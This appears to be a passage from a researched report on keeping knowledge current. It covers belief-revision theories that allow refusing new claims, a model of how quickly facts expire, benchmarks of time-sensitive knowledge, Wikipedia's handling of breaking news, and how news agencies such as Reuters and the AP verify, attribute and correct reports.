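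The postulate is more reasonable in the setting AGM was designed for. Daniel Lehmann explains in *Belief Revision and Rational Inference* that AGM assumes the world is not changing and that there is some good reason to prefer the new information to the old. It is therefore a theory of how to fit in a claim that has already been accepted. Nir Friedman and Joseph Halpern argue in *Belief Revision* that such postulates need a description of the situation they apply to. For a system that reads the web, the risk of accepting new information automatically depends on what counts as the new information. Accepting "the bridge has collapsed" would be reckless, but accepting "a local site has reported that the bridge has collapsed" carries little risk.

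A similar problem arises with Bayes' rule if a system treats a claim itself as something it has observed. The claim's probability rises to 1, and no later evidence can lower it. The bridge calculation avoided this by using only the reports as observations.

Katsuno and Mendelzon had to change the AGM postulates considerably to describe updates, but they kept the requirement to accept the new claim. Their theory therefore doesn't help when a reported change never happened, as with the false reports that Gabrielle Giffords had died.

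### Theories that allow refusal

*A Survey of non-Prioritized Belief Revision* (Hansson, 1999) reviews the alternatives to the success postulate, which are theories that give new information no special priority for being new. To compare them, suppose a gossip site reports that Anna Berg was born in Lisbon in 1938. The system has her birth year as 1963 from her birth certificate, believes that her mother was born in 1940, and has no information about where Berg was born.

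| Method | Rule | What happens to the report |
|---|---|---|
| AGM revision | Always accept the new claim | The system accepts Lisbon and 1938, and has to give up the mother's birth year too |
| Semi-revision | Accept a claim only if it has more value than the beliefs it contradicts | The certificate outweighs the gossip site, so nothing changes |
| Screened revision | Refuse whatever contradicts a protected core belief | If the mother's birth year is protected, nothing changes |
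| Credibility-limited revision | Refuse whatever is outside a set of credible claims | If the report is outside the set, nothing changes |
| Selective revision | Accept part of a claim if the whole is unacceptable | The system may accept Lisbon and leave out 1938 |

Selective revision could be useful for a long web page that mixes true and false statements. It would be unwise here, because a site that gets a birth year wrong by 25 years is an unreliable source for the birthplace.

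Hansson, Fermé and colleagues (2001), in *Credibility Limited Revision*, set out the fourth method formally. If C is the set of credible claims, then

K ∘ p = K \* p if p is in C, and K ∘ p = K otherwise.

C can contain claims that contradict each other. Before the historian found the certificate, 1961 and 1963 could both have been credible birth years for Berg.

If a system can reject some claims, other AGM rules have to change as well. Hansson and colleagues illustrate this with two claims, that a dinosaur is alive in Australia and that a tree of a species from the dinosaurs' time is alive there. Under one of AGM's further postulates, a system that rejects the dinosaur claim would have to accept both claims when they arrive together, so Hansson and colleagues replaced that postulate with a weaker one. A system using their method rejects the pair as a whole, including the claim about the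 tree. A system should therefore split a report into separate claims before judging it.

The theory doesn't explain where credibility comes from. Hansson and colleagues assume the set C. They prove that, under some plausible conditions, using such a set is equivalent to keeping a list of core beliefs and rejecting any claim that contradicts them, but somebody still has to choose the core beliefs. The theory also doesn't represent who made a claim, how they knew, or whether a second source copied the first.

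One possible fix is to calculate a probability from the reports, as in the bridge example, and count a claim as credible if it passes a threshold. But the system might then accept two claims separately without accepting them together, which breaks AGM's assumption that beliefs include their logical consequences. In the Stanford Encyclopedia's example, the threshold is 95%, and two claims each have a probability of 96%, but the probability that both are true is only 94%. A system that stores thousands of claims, each with a probability of 99%, should expect some of them to be false and be careful with conclusions that depend on many of them.

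Another weakness is that a refused claim has no effect on how later reports are judged. If the travel system refuses the first report of the bridge's collapse and forgets it, it will treat the second and third reports as if each were the first. Konieczny and Pino Pérez addressed this in 2008 with "improvement" operators, which make a claim more plausible without yet making it a belief, so that later reports can make it one.

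Marco Garapa's *Two Level Credibility-limited Revisions* adds a middle level of credibility. The system doesn't adopt a claim at that level as a belief, but it stops believing the opposite. The chatbots that denied the capture of Nicolás Maduro could have used this method to withdraw their denial without yet confirming the news.

### How quickly facts expire

A system can estimate how likely a claim is to have gone out of date even before it sees a new report. The simplest model is

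P(still true after t) = exp(−t/m)

where t is the age of the information and m is the average time that facts of this kind last. The model assumes that the chance of a change is the same in every month. If people hold an office for five years on average, the chance that it changes hands in a given month is about 1 in 60. With information that is 16 months old, the probability that the same person is still in office is exp(−16/60), or about 77%.

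ChatGPT's training data was also about 16 months old when Maduro was captured. A probability of 77% is too low for a model to flatly deny that an office has changed hands or to give the old name with full confidence, so if it can't search, it should give the date of its information along with the name.

The durations in this table are only illustrative, but they show how much the answer depends on the kind of fact.

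| Kind of fact | Average duration | Still true after 16 months | Age at which the probability falls to 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| A product's price | 3 months | 0.5% | 10 days |
| A football team's coach | 18 months | 41% | 2 months |
| A head of government | 5 years | 77% | 6 months |
| The city where a company has its headquarters | 40 years | 97% | 4 years |
| A birth date | Never changes | 100% | Never |

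A single rule for all old information would work badly. A system that must be 90% sure before it states something as fact should check who heads a government every six months, but checking birth dates that often would waste effort.

The model also helps to decide between an update and a revision. When a report contradicts a stored claim, the world may have changed, the old claim may have been wrong from the start, or the report may be wrong. Suppose that 1% of stored claims were wrong when the system learned them, and that the information is 16 months old. As with the bridge, a news site reports half of all real changes and corrections, and wrongly contradicts 1% of claims that are still true. Out of 10,000 stored claims of each kind, the site would contradict this many:

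| Explanation | Head of government | Birth year |
|---|---|---|
| The world changed | 1,159 (90%) | 0 |
| The old claim was always wrong | 50 (4%) | 50 (34%) |
| The new report is wrong | 76 (6%) | 99 (66%) |

If a site names a new prime minister, the system should probably believe it and record when the previous one's term ended. If the same site gives a new birth year for someone, the system should doubt the claim, since a birth year can't change. It should keep the old year, record the disagreement and look for a birth certificate.

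### Where the simple model fails

A constant rate is a poor assumption for offices with fixed terms. A model whose information about the US presidency dated from October 2024 was certain to be out of date 16 months later, because Joe Biden's term ended in between. A model with information from March 2025 was very likely to still be right after 16 months, but the formula gives both models the same probability of being out of date.

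An average can also hide large differences. Some prime ministers last months and some autocrats last decades, so a ruler who has already survived for twenty years is probably safer than a five-year average suggests. The rate can depend on events, too. *How often do Answers Change?* (Piryani, Mert and Jatowt, 2026) gives the example of the country leading the Olympic medal table, which may change within hours during the Games but can't change between them.

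The formula treats each fact separately, but one event can change many facts at once. In July 2025 Vietnam reduced its provinces and province-level cities from 63 to 34. *ViAdminShift* (2026) uses this reform to test language models. A system that had estimated each province's risk of change from its recent stability would have been confident about every province, even though the reform would have made it wrong about most of them on the same day.

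The age of a model's information is also uncertain. *Do Language Models Consistently Encode the Current Year?* (2026) describes a test with 18 facts that change regularly, such as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. If a model's knowledge of these facts were equally current, its answers would all point to about the same year, but every model's answers pointed to scattered years that were generally too early. The time since the cutoff is therefore only a minimum for t, and some of what a model has learned may be years older than the cutoff.

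Finally, the formula assumes that the claim was true to begin with. If the system was only 90% sure of it at the time, the probability that it is true 16 months later is 90% of 77%, or 69%.

In *Detecting Outdated Knowledge in Large Language Models*, Elbadry, Heakl and colleagues (2026) tested the constant-rate model on 3,511 questions about heads of government, sports coaches, chairs of organizations and owners. They estimated each fact's rate of change from its history before the language model's cutoff. Among facts that had changed before the cutoff, the method gave an outdated fact a higher risk score than a current one in 71% of comparisons, compared with 50% for guessing. For facts with no earlier change on record, the method did no better than guessing because it estimated their rate as zero. Using the average rate for similar offices would be an obvious improvement.

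The language models' own confidence was a worse guide. Measures based on it scored between 49% and 56% on the same kind of comparison, because a model can repeat an outdated name as fluently as a current one. Elbadry and colleagues also trained a probe, a small classifier that recognizes outdated facts from a model's internal activity, and it averaged 87%. When they could check only a fifth of the answers, they found 63% of the outdated ones using the probe and 49% using the constant-rate model.

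The probe's success is a little surprising, since a model can't have learned about events after its training. The probe may be detecting signs that a change was due, such as a coach's long tenure, but the experiments don't show whether it is. The language models were small, with at most 9 billion weights, and their training cutoffs were between 2022 and 2024. An outside user can't apply the method to a closed model, but anyone with a list of past officeholders can use the constant-rate formula.

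### Tests of time-sensitive knowledge

Early tests such as TimeQA, from 2021, asked about a fact at a stated time, such as who held a post in a particular year. FreshQA followed in 2023 with 600 handwritten questions, sorted by whether the answer never changes, changes slowly or changes fast. It also included questions with false premises, and its answers were updated regularly because a fixed answer key would soon have been wrong.

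RecencyQA, by Piryani and colleagues, makes finer distinctions. It sorts 4,031 questions into twelve classes, from answers that change within an hour to answers that never change. Models had to predict how soon an answer would change, which is roughly the information a system needs to choose m. The best of six open models picked the right class 52% of the time and was within one class 79% of the time. It did much worse when how soon an answer would change depended on circumstances. Given two descriptions of the situation that called for different classes, it got both right in 15% of cases.

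These scores probably understate what the models can do. Another language model wrote the labels, and when six graduate students labeled a sample of 240 questions, their majority choice matched the original label only 76% of the time. The models tested were also well behind the best available in late 2026. These problems don't explain the 15% result as easily, because the same model chose the right class more than 45% of the time for each description taken separately.

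How up to date a model appears also depends on the format of the test questions. *Time Present and Time Past* (2026) summarizes results from evolveQA, a 2025 benchmark built from dated reports by Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services and the World Health Organization. Accuracy was 6% to 31% lower on facts that had changed. Models often chose the current answer from a list but gave an outdated one when they had to answer in their own words. They had therefore picked up the newer fact in training but recalled the older one more easily. A multiple-choice test alone would overstate how current such a model's answers are in ordinary use.

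A good test should also catch models that assume too much has changed. A model that answered every question about Vietnam's provinces by describing a merger would do well on a test that covered only merged provinces. *ViAdminShift* includes places that the reform did not change, and it stores the old answers so that researchers can tell an outdated reply from an invented one. The answer keys of older tests also need checking. *Time Present and Time Past* cites 2026 research which found that fixed tests of factual knowledge penalize up-to-date models by marking correct current answers wrong when they differ from the old key.

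## How does Wikipedia handle events that are still unfolding?

Wikipedia's volunteer editors have covered the news almost since the encyclopedia began. According to The Wikipedian's *All the News That's Fit to Post, Part 1*, they first put articles about current events on the main page on the day of the September 11 attacks in 2001. They have argued about how to cover unfolding events ever since and have written down much of what they agreed on.

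A Wikipedia policy is a standard that editors normally have to follow. A guideline is advice that they should generally follow, with exceptions. An essay gives the opinion of one or more editors, and the wider community may never have approved it. The April 2024 version of the policy "What Wikipedia is not" describes the written rules as a record of what editors already agree on, and it allows editors to ignore any rule, even a policy, that truly prevents them from improving the encyclopedia. A developer who gave policies, guidelines and essays to an AI system as instructions would need to label each one, or the system might enforce one editor's opinion as a binding rule.

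### "Wikipedia is not a newspaper"

The best-known rule about news is the part of that policy headed "Wikipedia is not a newspaper". Editors may not publish their own reporting, so someone who sees a bridge collapse can't add it to an article until a reliable source has covered it. They also shouldn't write an article about every event in the news, or every person involved in one, because most of these events don't matter for long.

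Wikipedia's policy encourages editors to keep articles up to date and to write separate ones about significant current events. However, breaking news "should not be emphasized or otherwise treated differently from other information". A new claim therefore needs as good a source as an old one, and gets no extra space for being new. This is a sensible defense against recency bias, the habit of preferring an item because it has a newer date.

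Wikipedia's essay on news policy abuse criticizes editors who cite the policy to delete valid articles, as if it required Wikipedia to stay two or three years out of date. The essay is right that no such rule exists. But the policy does exclude most newsworthy events, so an editor who cites it against a minor story is not necessarily abusing it.

The 2024 rules also recommended taking fast-moving stories to Wikinews, a sister project for original reporting. That advice is now obsolete. *Wikimedia Foundation closes Wikinews after 21 years* (koavf, Asked42 and colleagues, 2026) reports that the nonprofit foundation that runs both projects decided to make every edition of Wikinews read-only from 4 May. One reason was that Wikipedia's articles already covered the same events, often in real time, according to Giardina's *Wikimedia Foundation is shutting down news project Wikinews*.

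### When an event gets its own article

A topic can have its own Wikipedia article if it is notable, which roughly means that reliable, independent sources have covered it in some depth. Under the May 2024 version of Wikipedia's guideline *Notability (events)*, an event is more likely to qualify if it has lasting effects, affects a large area, or still receives serious coverage after the first burst of reports. Wide newspaper coverage alone isn't enough for most crimes, accidents and deaths to qualify.

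Nobody can know most of this on the first day, so the guideline recommends waiting before creating an article or proposing to delete one. Because early coverage may contain mistakes, editors should first add a section to an existing article if they can. In 2009, news organizations reported that a man planned to travel to Washington to assassinate George W. Bush, then reported several days later that he had no such plan. Once an article exists, editors should wait a few days before proposing to delete it. In June of that year, an editor started an article about a train collision on the Washington Metro an hour after the crash, while the rescue was still going on.

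Under the guideline, newspapers that reprint the same agency story or base their own reports on it count as one source, as do outlets under common control. Editors may not use such reports to verify one another. By this standard, the outlets that repeated NPR's false report of Gabrielle Giffords' death did not corroborate it.

But an event can be notable even if the first reports about it were wrong. In 2005 an American woman, Jennifer Wilbanks, disappeared shortly before her wedding, and many people feared a crime, but she had run away. Under the guideline, an article about a likely crime should stay even if it turns out that no crime occurred, because the event is no less notable. Editors still have to correct the facts. The guideline can therefore help an AI system decide how much attention an event deserves, but it helps much less in deciding which reports to believe.

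### The ten-year test

Wikipedia editors use the word "recentism" for giving recent events more weight than a long view would justify. Wikipedia's essay on recentism suggests asking whether an addition will still seem relevant in ten or twenty years. For example, a reader in 2040 will probably want a similar amount of detail about the US presidential elections of 2000 and 2020, even though in 2020 it might have seemed natural to write more about that year's.

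One cause of recentism is that recent sources are easier to find. An editor is more likely to cite a 2010 story on CNN's website than a 1970 issue of the *Thai Post*, regardless of which is more reliable. An AI system that searches the web has the same problem, which may be worse if its search engine ranks newer pages higher.

It is sometimes right for new information to take over an article. In October 2012, when accusations of sexual abuse against the late British television presenter Jimmy Savile became public, editors changed the article about him more than 700 times, compared with 85 times earlier that year. They eventually gave the scandal its own article. The abuse is now the main thing many people know about Savile, which means much of that attention passed the ten-year test. A system that automatically discounted bursts of news would have given too little weight to the most important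 fact in the article.

The essay also lists benefits of recentism. Volunteers can produce a well-sourced account of a disaster while it is happening, which no printed encyclopedia could do. Big events attract readers, some of whom become editors. An article written at the time also preserves links to news pages, so archives can copy the pages before they disappear. Wikimedia Aotearoa New Zealand's *Recentism* (2025) makes a similar case. It describes editors debating whether that year's measles outbreak should have its own article or be part of a longer one about measles in New Zealand, and treats recentism as something to balance rather than eliminate. An AI system also has good reason to save its sources early, although it doesn't need to recruit volunteers.

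### A stricter standard for medicine

Medical claims on Wikipedia need a stronger source than a report in a good newspaper. Editors should use reviews, which bring together the findings of many studies. Wiki Education's *poor medical sources*, a page for people learning to edit Wikipedia, lists sources to avoid, including popular news articles, blogs, predatory journals and nearly all individual research papers, even those by top researchers in top journals.

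If a trial finds that a new drug halves the risk of a stroke and forty newspapers report it, a Wikipedia editor should still wait for a review before stating that the drug works, rather than rely on the newspapers or the trial's own paper. The trial's result may be due to chance or bad design, and a review can show whether other trials found the same thing. But reviews take time, and in the first weeks of an epidemic there may be none. A patient who asks an AI system about the new drug should still get an answer, so the system should describe the result as the finding of a single trial.

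Wikipedia relies on publication instead of checking claims itself because its editors are mostly anonymous and readers can't tell which of them are experts. This can delay updates unnecessarily. An editor who ran a proof checker on the 2026 theorem about matrix multiplication could not cite the checker's output, because that would be original research. An AI system that can run the checker has no reason to wait for a journal to publish the proof.

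### The Sago mine

On 2 January 2006 an explosion trapped thirteen men in the Sago coal mine in West Virginia. Late the next evening, news organizations reported that rescuers had found twelve of them alive. Wikipedia repeated the report for about three hours, but twelve of the men had died and only one had survived.

Waiting for two or three sources would not have prevented the mistake. Far more than three sources reported the story, but it began with a misunderstood message from the rescue team, which relatives, officials and reporters passed on. As with Giffords, asking the sources how they knew would have been more useful.

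Wikipedia's *Let the dust settle* recommends considering a source's stability as well as its reliability. A newspaper with an excellent record may still be revising its story every hour. At Sago, the outlets were reliable by the usual standard, but their account was only minutes old and nobody had yet brought the men out. A system that stores only a reliability score for each outlet would not show that the account was still unsettled, because the score would be the same at midnight as a week later.

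### The killing of Charlie Kirk

On 10 September 2025 a gunman shot and killed Charlie Kirk, a right-wing American activist, while he was speaking at a university in Utah. The next day people viewed Wikipedia's article about Kirk 15 million times, according to Euronews' *Charlie Kirk tops Wikipedia's list of most-read articles in 2025* (2025). That was about a third of the article's views for the year.

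Early accounts of the Charlie Kirk shooting contained small errors. In the Metabunk forum thread *Charlie Kirk Shooting*, West quoted one that put the shooting at approximately 12:10 p.m. Kirk had only just appeared then, and the shot came at 12:23. The account has numbered references in Wikipedia's style and may be an early version of Wikipedia's article.

Officials made more serious errors. Within hours, the director of the FBI, Kash Patel, announced that "the subject" was in custody, and Utah's governor said that police had detained a "person of interest". Less than two hours after the first announcement, Patel said that the subject had been released. An editor who cited both officials and wrote that police had caught the killer would have been wrong, while one who wrote only that Patel had announced that someone was in custody would just have needed to add the release. There were also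 rumors that the gunman's cartridges carried slogans about "transgender ideology". Two days later officials released the actual inscriptions, which were a mixture of internet jokes and popular culture, including a line from an antifascist song. An editor who waited until then could have quoted the inscriptions instead of the rumor.

Editors can put a notice on an article about an event that is still heavily in the news, to warn readers that the information may change. Administrators can also restrict who may edit the article. *Charlie Kirk* (intuitivefred888, 2025) is a copy of Wikipedia's biography of Kirk, reposted on the day of the shooting, and it already has the label "extended-confirmed-protected". Only accounts at least 30 days old with at least 500 edits can change a page with this label.

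Molly White, a writer and longtime Wikipedia editor, quotes the journalist Stephen Harrison, who writes that in the first 24 hours volunteers protected Kirk's biography from a wave of edits suggesting that he "deserved it", and deleted such comments within minutes or seconds. A wrong time or a false report of an arrest is harder to recognize than an insult because it looks like any other sentence, and an experienced editor with a newspaper to cite can add it to a protected page.

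Other disputes were about wording. The copy from 10 September says that Kirk promoted "the antisemitic Cultural Marxism conspiracy theory". A Fox News opinion piece hostile to Wikipedia notes that editors later removed the word "antisemitic". Both versions say that Kirk promoted the theory, and more reporting on the shooting could not have settled how to describe the theory. Wolfshead Online, a blog also hostile to Wikipedia's editors, describes an argument over the word "assassination". Some editors wanted the opening sentence to attribute the word to others, even though it was in the article's title. The blog treats this as political bias, but "assassination" usually implies a political motive, and nobody had established one in the first hours.

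Editors also disagreed about who deserved an article. *Wikipedia debates deleting the profile page of Charlie Kirk's wife, Erika* (Dorgan, 2025) reports that an editor created the page the day after Kirk was shot, and that others soon proposed deleting it because independent sources had written little about her. She then succeeded her husband as head of Turning Point USA, and the page remained. Nobody could have cited a source on 11 September for her future importance, so waiting was better than a quick decision either way.

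Wikipedia's critics saw the same rule very differently. *Wikipedia editors attempted to delete Charlotte murder article* (Spector, 2025) describes a dispute from the same month over the killing of Iryna Zarutska, a Ukrainian refugee who was stabbed to death on a train in North Carolina. Some editors wanted to delete the article, and some removed the suspect's name. The editors argued from notability, but Spector, following a report in The Free Press, presented the dispute as an attempt to suppress information. The guideline does discourage articles about most crimes, but it requires editors to predict whether an event will have lasting significance, and people with different politics will readily suspect one another's predictions. *Extraordinary eruption of "EVIL" explained* (Bri and Smallbones, 2025) notes that most of that month's negative coverage of Wikipedia concerned Kirk's killing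 and its aftermath.

Some central facts remain unsettled more than a year after Kirk's killing. Tyler Robinson, whom prosecutors accuse of the shooting, pleaded not guilty in September 2026, and his trial is due to begin in June 2028. Until then, an article can state as fact that a gunman killed Kirk, but it can only report that prosecutors accuse Robinson of being that gunman.

### When attention fades

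After the 2011 earthquake and tsunami in Japan, different parts of the Wikipedia article gave contradictory death tolls and tsunami heights. An editor called Dcoetzee solved part of the problem by creating templates for the numbers of dead and missing, according to MediaShift (2011), which drew on a study of the coverage by Brian Keegan, Darren Gergle and Noshir Contractor. Editors could then change a number once, and the new figure would appear everywhere on the page.

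This prevents a common error, in which someone corrects the first paragraph but leaves the old figure in the fifth. It doesn't show whether the new figure is right, and a mistake in the template will appear everywhere the template is used. Still, the idea is simple, and AI systems could copy it when they write reference pages.

The recentism essay suggests a thorough rewrite once there are fewer daily edits. Editors can cut most of the day-by-day detail, merge articles that no longer need to be separate, and replace early news reports, especially inaccurate ones, with historical or scholarly accounts. For Sago, this would mean citing a later investigation instead of a story from the night of the rescue.

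However, the rewrite is optional, and the people who rushed to write the article may have moved on. The essay's example of a draft that improves with time is the article on a 2004 sexual assault trial on Pitcairn Island, which editors built up day by day. In March 2016, almost twelve years later, it still had a cleanup label. One article can't show how common this is, but no one is required to come back. An AI system could do better by scheduling a second look when it first writes the page. That second look would still come too late for many readers of a page like Kirk's, who came on the first day and may never return.

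### Reviewing edits before readers see them

Wikipedia normally publishes an edit immediately and relies on other editors to fix any problems afterwards. Some language editions use Flagged Revisions, which German Wikipedia first adopted in 2008. In the usual version, edits by newcomers and people without accounts stay hidden from ordinary readers until a trusted editor approves them. On German Wikipedia, people with accounts need at least 300 edits, including 30 with comments, to gain trusted status automatically. English Wikipedia has a similar system, Pending Changes, but uses it on only a small percentage of pages.

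In *Readers prefer ChatGPT over Wikipedia*, Bayer reviews a 2022 study by Chau Tran and colleagues, who measured how introducing Flagged Revisions affected 17 language editions. The feature was very effective at hiding low-quality edits. The researchers had expected it to discourage participation, but they found little evidence of this across each community as a whole. They also found no measurable improvement in the quality of submitted edits.

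In an informal experiment in 2018 and 2019, Hungarian Wikipedia let readers see edits that nobody had reviewed. The share of damaging edits rose by only 2 or 3 percentage points, but their number rose by considerably more because people without accounts made more edits of every kind. The experiment found little effect on the community's growth, but it suggests that hiding unreviewed edits had discouraged some casual contributors.

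The 17 editions use the feature differently, so they are not a clean test of a single system. Zache, a Wikipedia editor, pointed out in a comment on Bayer's review that Finnish Wikipedia uses it to review edits after publication, and that Hungarian Wikipedia hand-picks a small number of reviewers. The result for hiding bad edits is still convincing, because the software does this directly where editors configure it to. The effect on participation is less certain because the result averages over communities with different rules.

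Review can also take too long. In 2023, edits to Russian Wikipedia by people without accounts waited a median of more than 13 days for review. That might be acceptable for an article about a medieval king, but an earthquake's death toll would be out of date by then. Review also doesn't catch every kind of error. A reviewer who looked at the Sago article at midnight would have found the false report of a rescue in every major news outlet and approved the edit. An AI system that reviews new claims before storing them will likewise stop careless and malicious ones, but to stop a mistake that everyone is making, it will need better evidence than those same reports.

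### What a program would have to judge

A program could apply parts of these rules without much difficulty. Other parts work only because people decide what they mean in each case.

| Rule | What a program can check | What someone has to judge |
|---|---|---|
| Copied reports count once | Shared wording, or a phrase such as "AP reported" | Whether two differently worded reports go back to the same person |
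| An event needs lasting significance | How many outlets cover it, and for how long | On the first day, whether it will matter later |
| Recent events get no extra space | How much of an article is about the past year | Whether the new material deserves the space, as much of it did for Savile |
| Medical claims need reviews | Whether a paper is a review | What to tell people before a review exists |
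| Editors may ignore a rule that prevents improvement | Very little | Whether this is such a case |

The list of headlines on Wikipedia's main page has the same division. The Wikipedian explains that an article needs a recent update to qualify, and that one sentence is too little but five good ones are plenty. A program can count the sentences. The event must also be significant enough, which the list's instructions call "highly subjective". Editors settle that by arguing until they broadly agree, so the outcome depends on which editors take part.

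A developer could replace this discussion with several copies of a language model that debate each case and vote. This would be fast, but the copies have the same training and will tend to make the same mistakes, so their agreement would be weak evidence, like agreement among news sites that all rely on the same police message. Wikipedia's arguments are slow and often bad-tempered, but they include people who know different things and want different outcomes.

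## How do newsrooms verify reports and correct mistakes?

Wikipedia's editors can wait until a reliable outlet has published a claim, but the outlet has to decide whether to publish it. Some of the most detailed rules for that decision come from news agencies, which sell their reports to other outlets, so their mistakes can spread widely. According to the Associated Press' *Statement of News Values and Principles* (2024), more than half the world's population sees the agency's material on any given day.

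### What reporters check before they publish

A reporter first has to find out how a source knows what they claim. Reuters' *Standards & Values* says a Reuters journalist or camera that witnessed an event is generally the best source on it. When neither was there, the agency prefers a source who agrees to be named, because that person is responsible for the information. If the source won't be named, the reporter has to consider the person's track record, position and motive. Reuters also tells journalists pursuing their own investigations to try to disprove a story as well as prove it.

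Newsrooms next check whether anyone else supports the claim. PBS, the American public television network, generally wants at least two authoritative, independent sources that it can quote by name before its programs include breaking news or a controversial claim. The sources' independence matters as much as their number, as NPR found when it wrongly reported that Gabrielle Giffords had died.

Anonymous sources have to meet further requirements. The Associated Press' *When is it OK to use anonymous sources* allows them only for information, not opinion, and only if that information is essential to the story and unavailable any other way. The source must also be reliable and in a position to know. The agency routinely requires more than one independent source for such material, and a manager must approve every use. In exceptional cases, Reuters will publish a story based on a single anonymous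 source who is trusted and has direct knowledge, but the story needs special authorization.

Reuters journalists promise to protect sources on behalf of the agency, so a supervisor with a good editorial reason can ask who a source is. The supervisor can then judge whether the source could know what they claim, which readers cannot do.

Newsrooms need to check pictures separately, because confirming an event doesn't confirm a picture of it, as the fake photograph of Nicolás Maduro's arrest showed. Reuters doesn't accept "handout" alone as a label and wants the supplier's name, as in "U.S. Army Photo". For a picture from social media, a careful checker looks for earlier copies, compares the buildings and weather with other records of the place, and tries to reach whoever took it.

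Reuters also warns its staff against translating a quote back into its original language. If a French politician speaks to an American newspaper, someone who translates the printed English back into French will almost certainly get the words wrong. A chatbot can easily make this mistake if it finds only the English version and gives a French user its own translation as a direct quote. Reuters recommends paraphrasing instead, and an AI system should do the same.

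### What the wording tells a reader

The Associated Press attributes any disputable fact that its own journalists did not witness, gather or confirm. It puts the attribution in the same sentence as the fact and repeats it in later paragraphs unless the source is perfectly clear. In a report that follows this rule, a statement without attribution is therefore a strong claim, because the agency itself is vouching for it.

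Newsrooms have no shared scale for these phrases, but their ordinary meanings are fairly clear. For the bridge in the flood, they would be:

| Wording | What the outlet vouches for |
|---|---|
| "The bridge has collapsed" | The collapse itself |
| "We have confirmed that the bridge has collapsed" | The collapse, and that its own staff checked |
| "Police say the bridge has collapsed" | That the police said so |
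| "A local site reports a collapse, which we have not confirmed" | That the site published the report |
| "There are unconfirmed reports of a collapse" | Only that somebody has made the claim |

These phrases don't correspond to fixed probabilities. "Police say" is strong evidence if an officer is on the riverbank, and much weaker if the police are passing on a phone call. "Confirmed" can mean that a reporter saw the gap in the road, or that a second official repeated the same rumor. It helps to describe the source in more detail, as in the Associated Press's example, "a senior official in the agency directly involved in the discussions". The AP also asks reporters to describe the source's motive when it is relevant. Reuters forbids its journalists to write "sources" when they have only one.

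In *Lies, Damn Lies, and Viral Content*, a 2015 report for the Tow Center, the journalist Craig Silverman studied how news sites covered more than a hundred unverified rumors. Many sites hedged a claim in the article but stated it as fact in the headline. Many also never returned to the story once the truth was known. An AI system that reads only headlines and search snippets will tend to collect the most confident version of each rumor.

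Some outlets add a general warning to breaking news. Poynter quotes one from NPR, which told its audience that some things the media report "will later turn out to be wrong". This is honest, but it applies equally to every sentence in the story, so readers can't tell which ones to doubt. Poynter also quotes a passage from NPR's handbook about a more useful practice. In the coverage it describes, NPR kept reminding listeners how much was unknown, explained what was new when information changed, and gave a source for every important detail.

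### The Boston Marathon bombing

On 15 April 2013 two bombs exploded near the finish line of the Boston Marathon and killed three people. Two days later CNN reported that police had arrested a suspect. Fox News, the Boston Globe and the Associated Press carried similar reports, which relied on unnamed law enforcement sources. No one had been arrested, and the FBI issued a statement denying the reports and asking the media to check with official channels before reporting.

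The Associated Press made this error even though it had avoided the Giffords error two years earlier. The outlets had sources in law enforcement, but as in the Giffords case, those officials may only have been repeating the same rumor. NBC's Pete Williams, working under the same pressure, reported that there had been no arrest.

On 18 April the New York Post filled its front page with a photograph of two young men at the race, under the headline "Bag Men" and a line saying that federal investigators were seeking them. Neither had anything to do with the bombing. The Post's editor replied that investigators had circulated the picture to identify the men, and that the newspaper had never called them suspects. That defense addresses only the literal wording, and most people who saw the page would have concluded that the men were suspects. The photograph was real, but the newspaper failed to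 verify what it showed, which was two people with bags in a crowd.

That night, after the FBI had released pictures of the real suspects without naming them, Reddit and Twitter users decided that one was a missing university student. Some claimed that the police had named him on the radio, and several journalists repeated the name. He was innocent, and hardly anyone who repeated his name had a source beyond other people's posts. The Associated Press's ban on quoting posts by people whose identity is unknown would have kept most of this out of a news report.

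A later mistake shows how an approval process can fail. In November 2022 an Associated Press bulletin wrongly blamed Russian missiles for a strike that killed two people in Poland. Bauder reports in *AP fires reporter, reviews sourcing rules after Poland missile-strike error* (2022) that the agency fired a reporter and reviewed its rules on anonymous sources. The bulletin had relied on one unnamed American intelligence official. The editors reportedly thought a senior manager had approved the source, but the manager had approved the official only for earlier stories. Approval should apply to a particular claim, since a source may know about one event and be guessing about the next. For the same reason, an AI system should assess each claim from a website separately, even if the website is on its trusted list. Bauder's account also relies partly on unnamed people at the agency, which suggests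 that news organizations find it hard to give up anonymous sources.

### Does competition defeat the rules?

These failures support the view that the rules work until a big story breaks. An outlet that waits may lose its audience to one that doesn't, and waiting does little for the public if everyone has already heard the rumor elsewhere. Older internal BBC guidance acknowledges this pressure, arguing that rolling news means journalists can no longer sit and wait for a second source on a major story, so "we must find one". That is good advice, but some stories have no second source in the first hour.

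Reuters tells its journalists that it is better to be late than wrong, but it makes an exception for rumors that are moving a financial market. Reuters believes it has a duty to tell readers why prices are changing, and if they are changing violently enough, it may publish a rumor before it can verify or refute it. The exception is reasonable because the rumor's effect on the market is a fact whether or not the rumor is true.

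Outlets can also publish early without vouching for everything they have heard. The BBC guidance says the first picture of a natural disaster or a bombing will be partial or confused, but that this is no great problem if journalists attribute carefully and are clear about what they don't know. In an emergency, such a report can save lives. On 19 April 2013, while police searched for the surviving bomber, the authorities asked people in and around Boston to stay indoors. A broadcaster didn't need a second source to relay that request, because the request itself was the news. By contrast, hearing about a real arrest an hour sooner would have helped almost nobody, and believing the false report of one could have made people less careful. Competition explains much of the rush to report, but it doesn't excuse it when the public gains so little from speed.

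Outlets disagree about how to handle rumors they can neither confirm nor refute. Buttry says some prefer not to mention them, but points out that debunking a widely read rumor can be a public service. A chatbot can seldom stay silent, because users ask it about the rumor directly, but it can still describe what it found and who is making the claim.

### Updates, corrections and kills

A newsroom may correct a report with a visible note or simply replace the text, which matters to anyone who has already copied it. Reuters' policy is unusually detailed because its clients trade on its reports and republish them. *Criteria 6.5*, a page of the International Fact-Checking Network (IFCN), reproduces the policy in full. The table combines Reuters' categories with two that most newsrooms use.

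| Form | When to use it | What happens to the old text |
|---|---|---|
| Update | Events have moved on, or there is more to report | A newer version appears, with no admission of error |
| Clarification | The text was accurate but could mislead | The outlet adds an explanation, usually with a note |
| Refile | A typing error or other slip that doesn't affect the meaning | A new version replaces it, with a line naming the change |
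| Correction | A factual error that matters | A new version replaces it, with "CORRECTED" in the headline and a line explaining why |
| Official correction | The source admits to having given wrong information | The same, with "OFFICIAL" added |
| Withdrawal, or "kill" | The story is wrong from top to bottom | Reuters deletes it and publishes a notice giving the reason |

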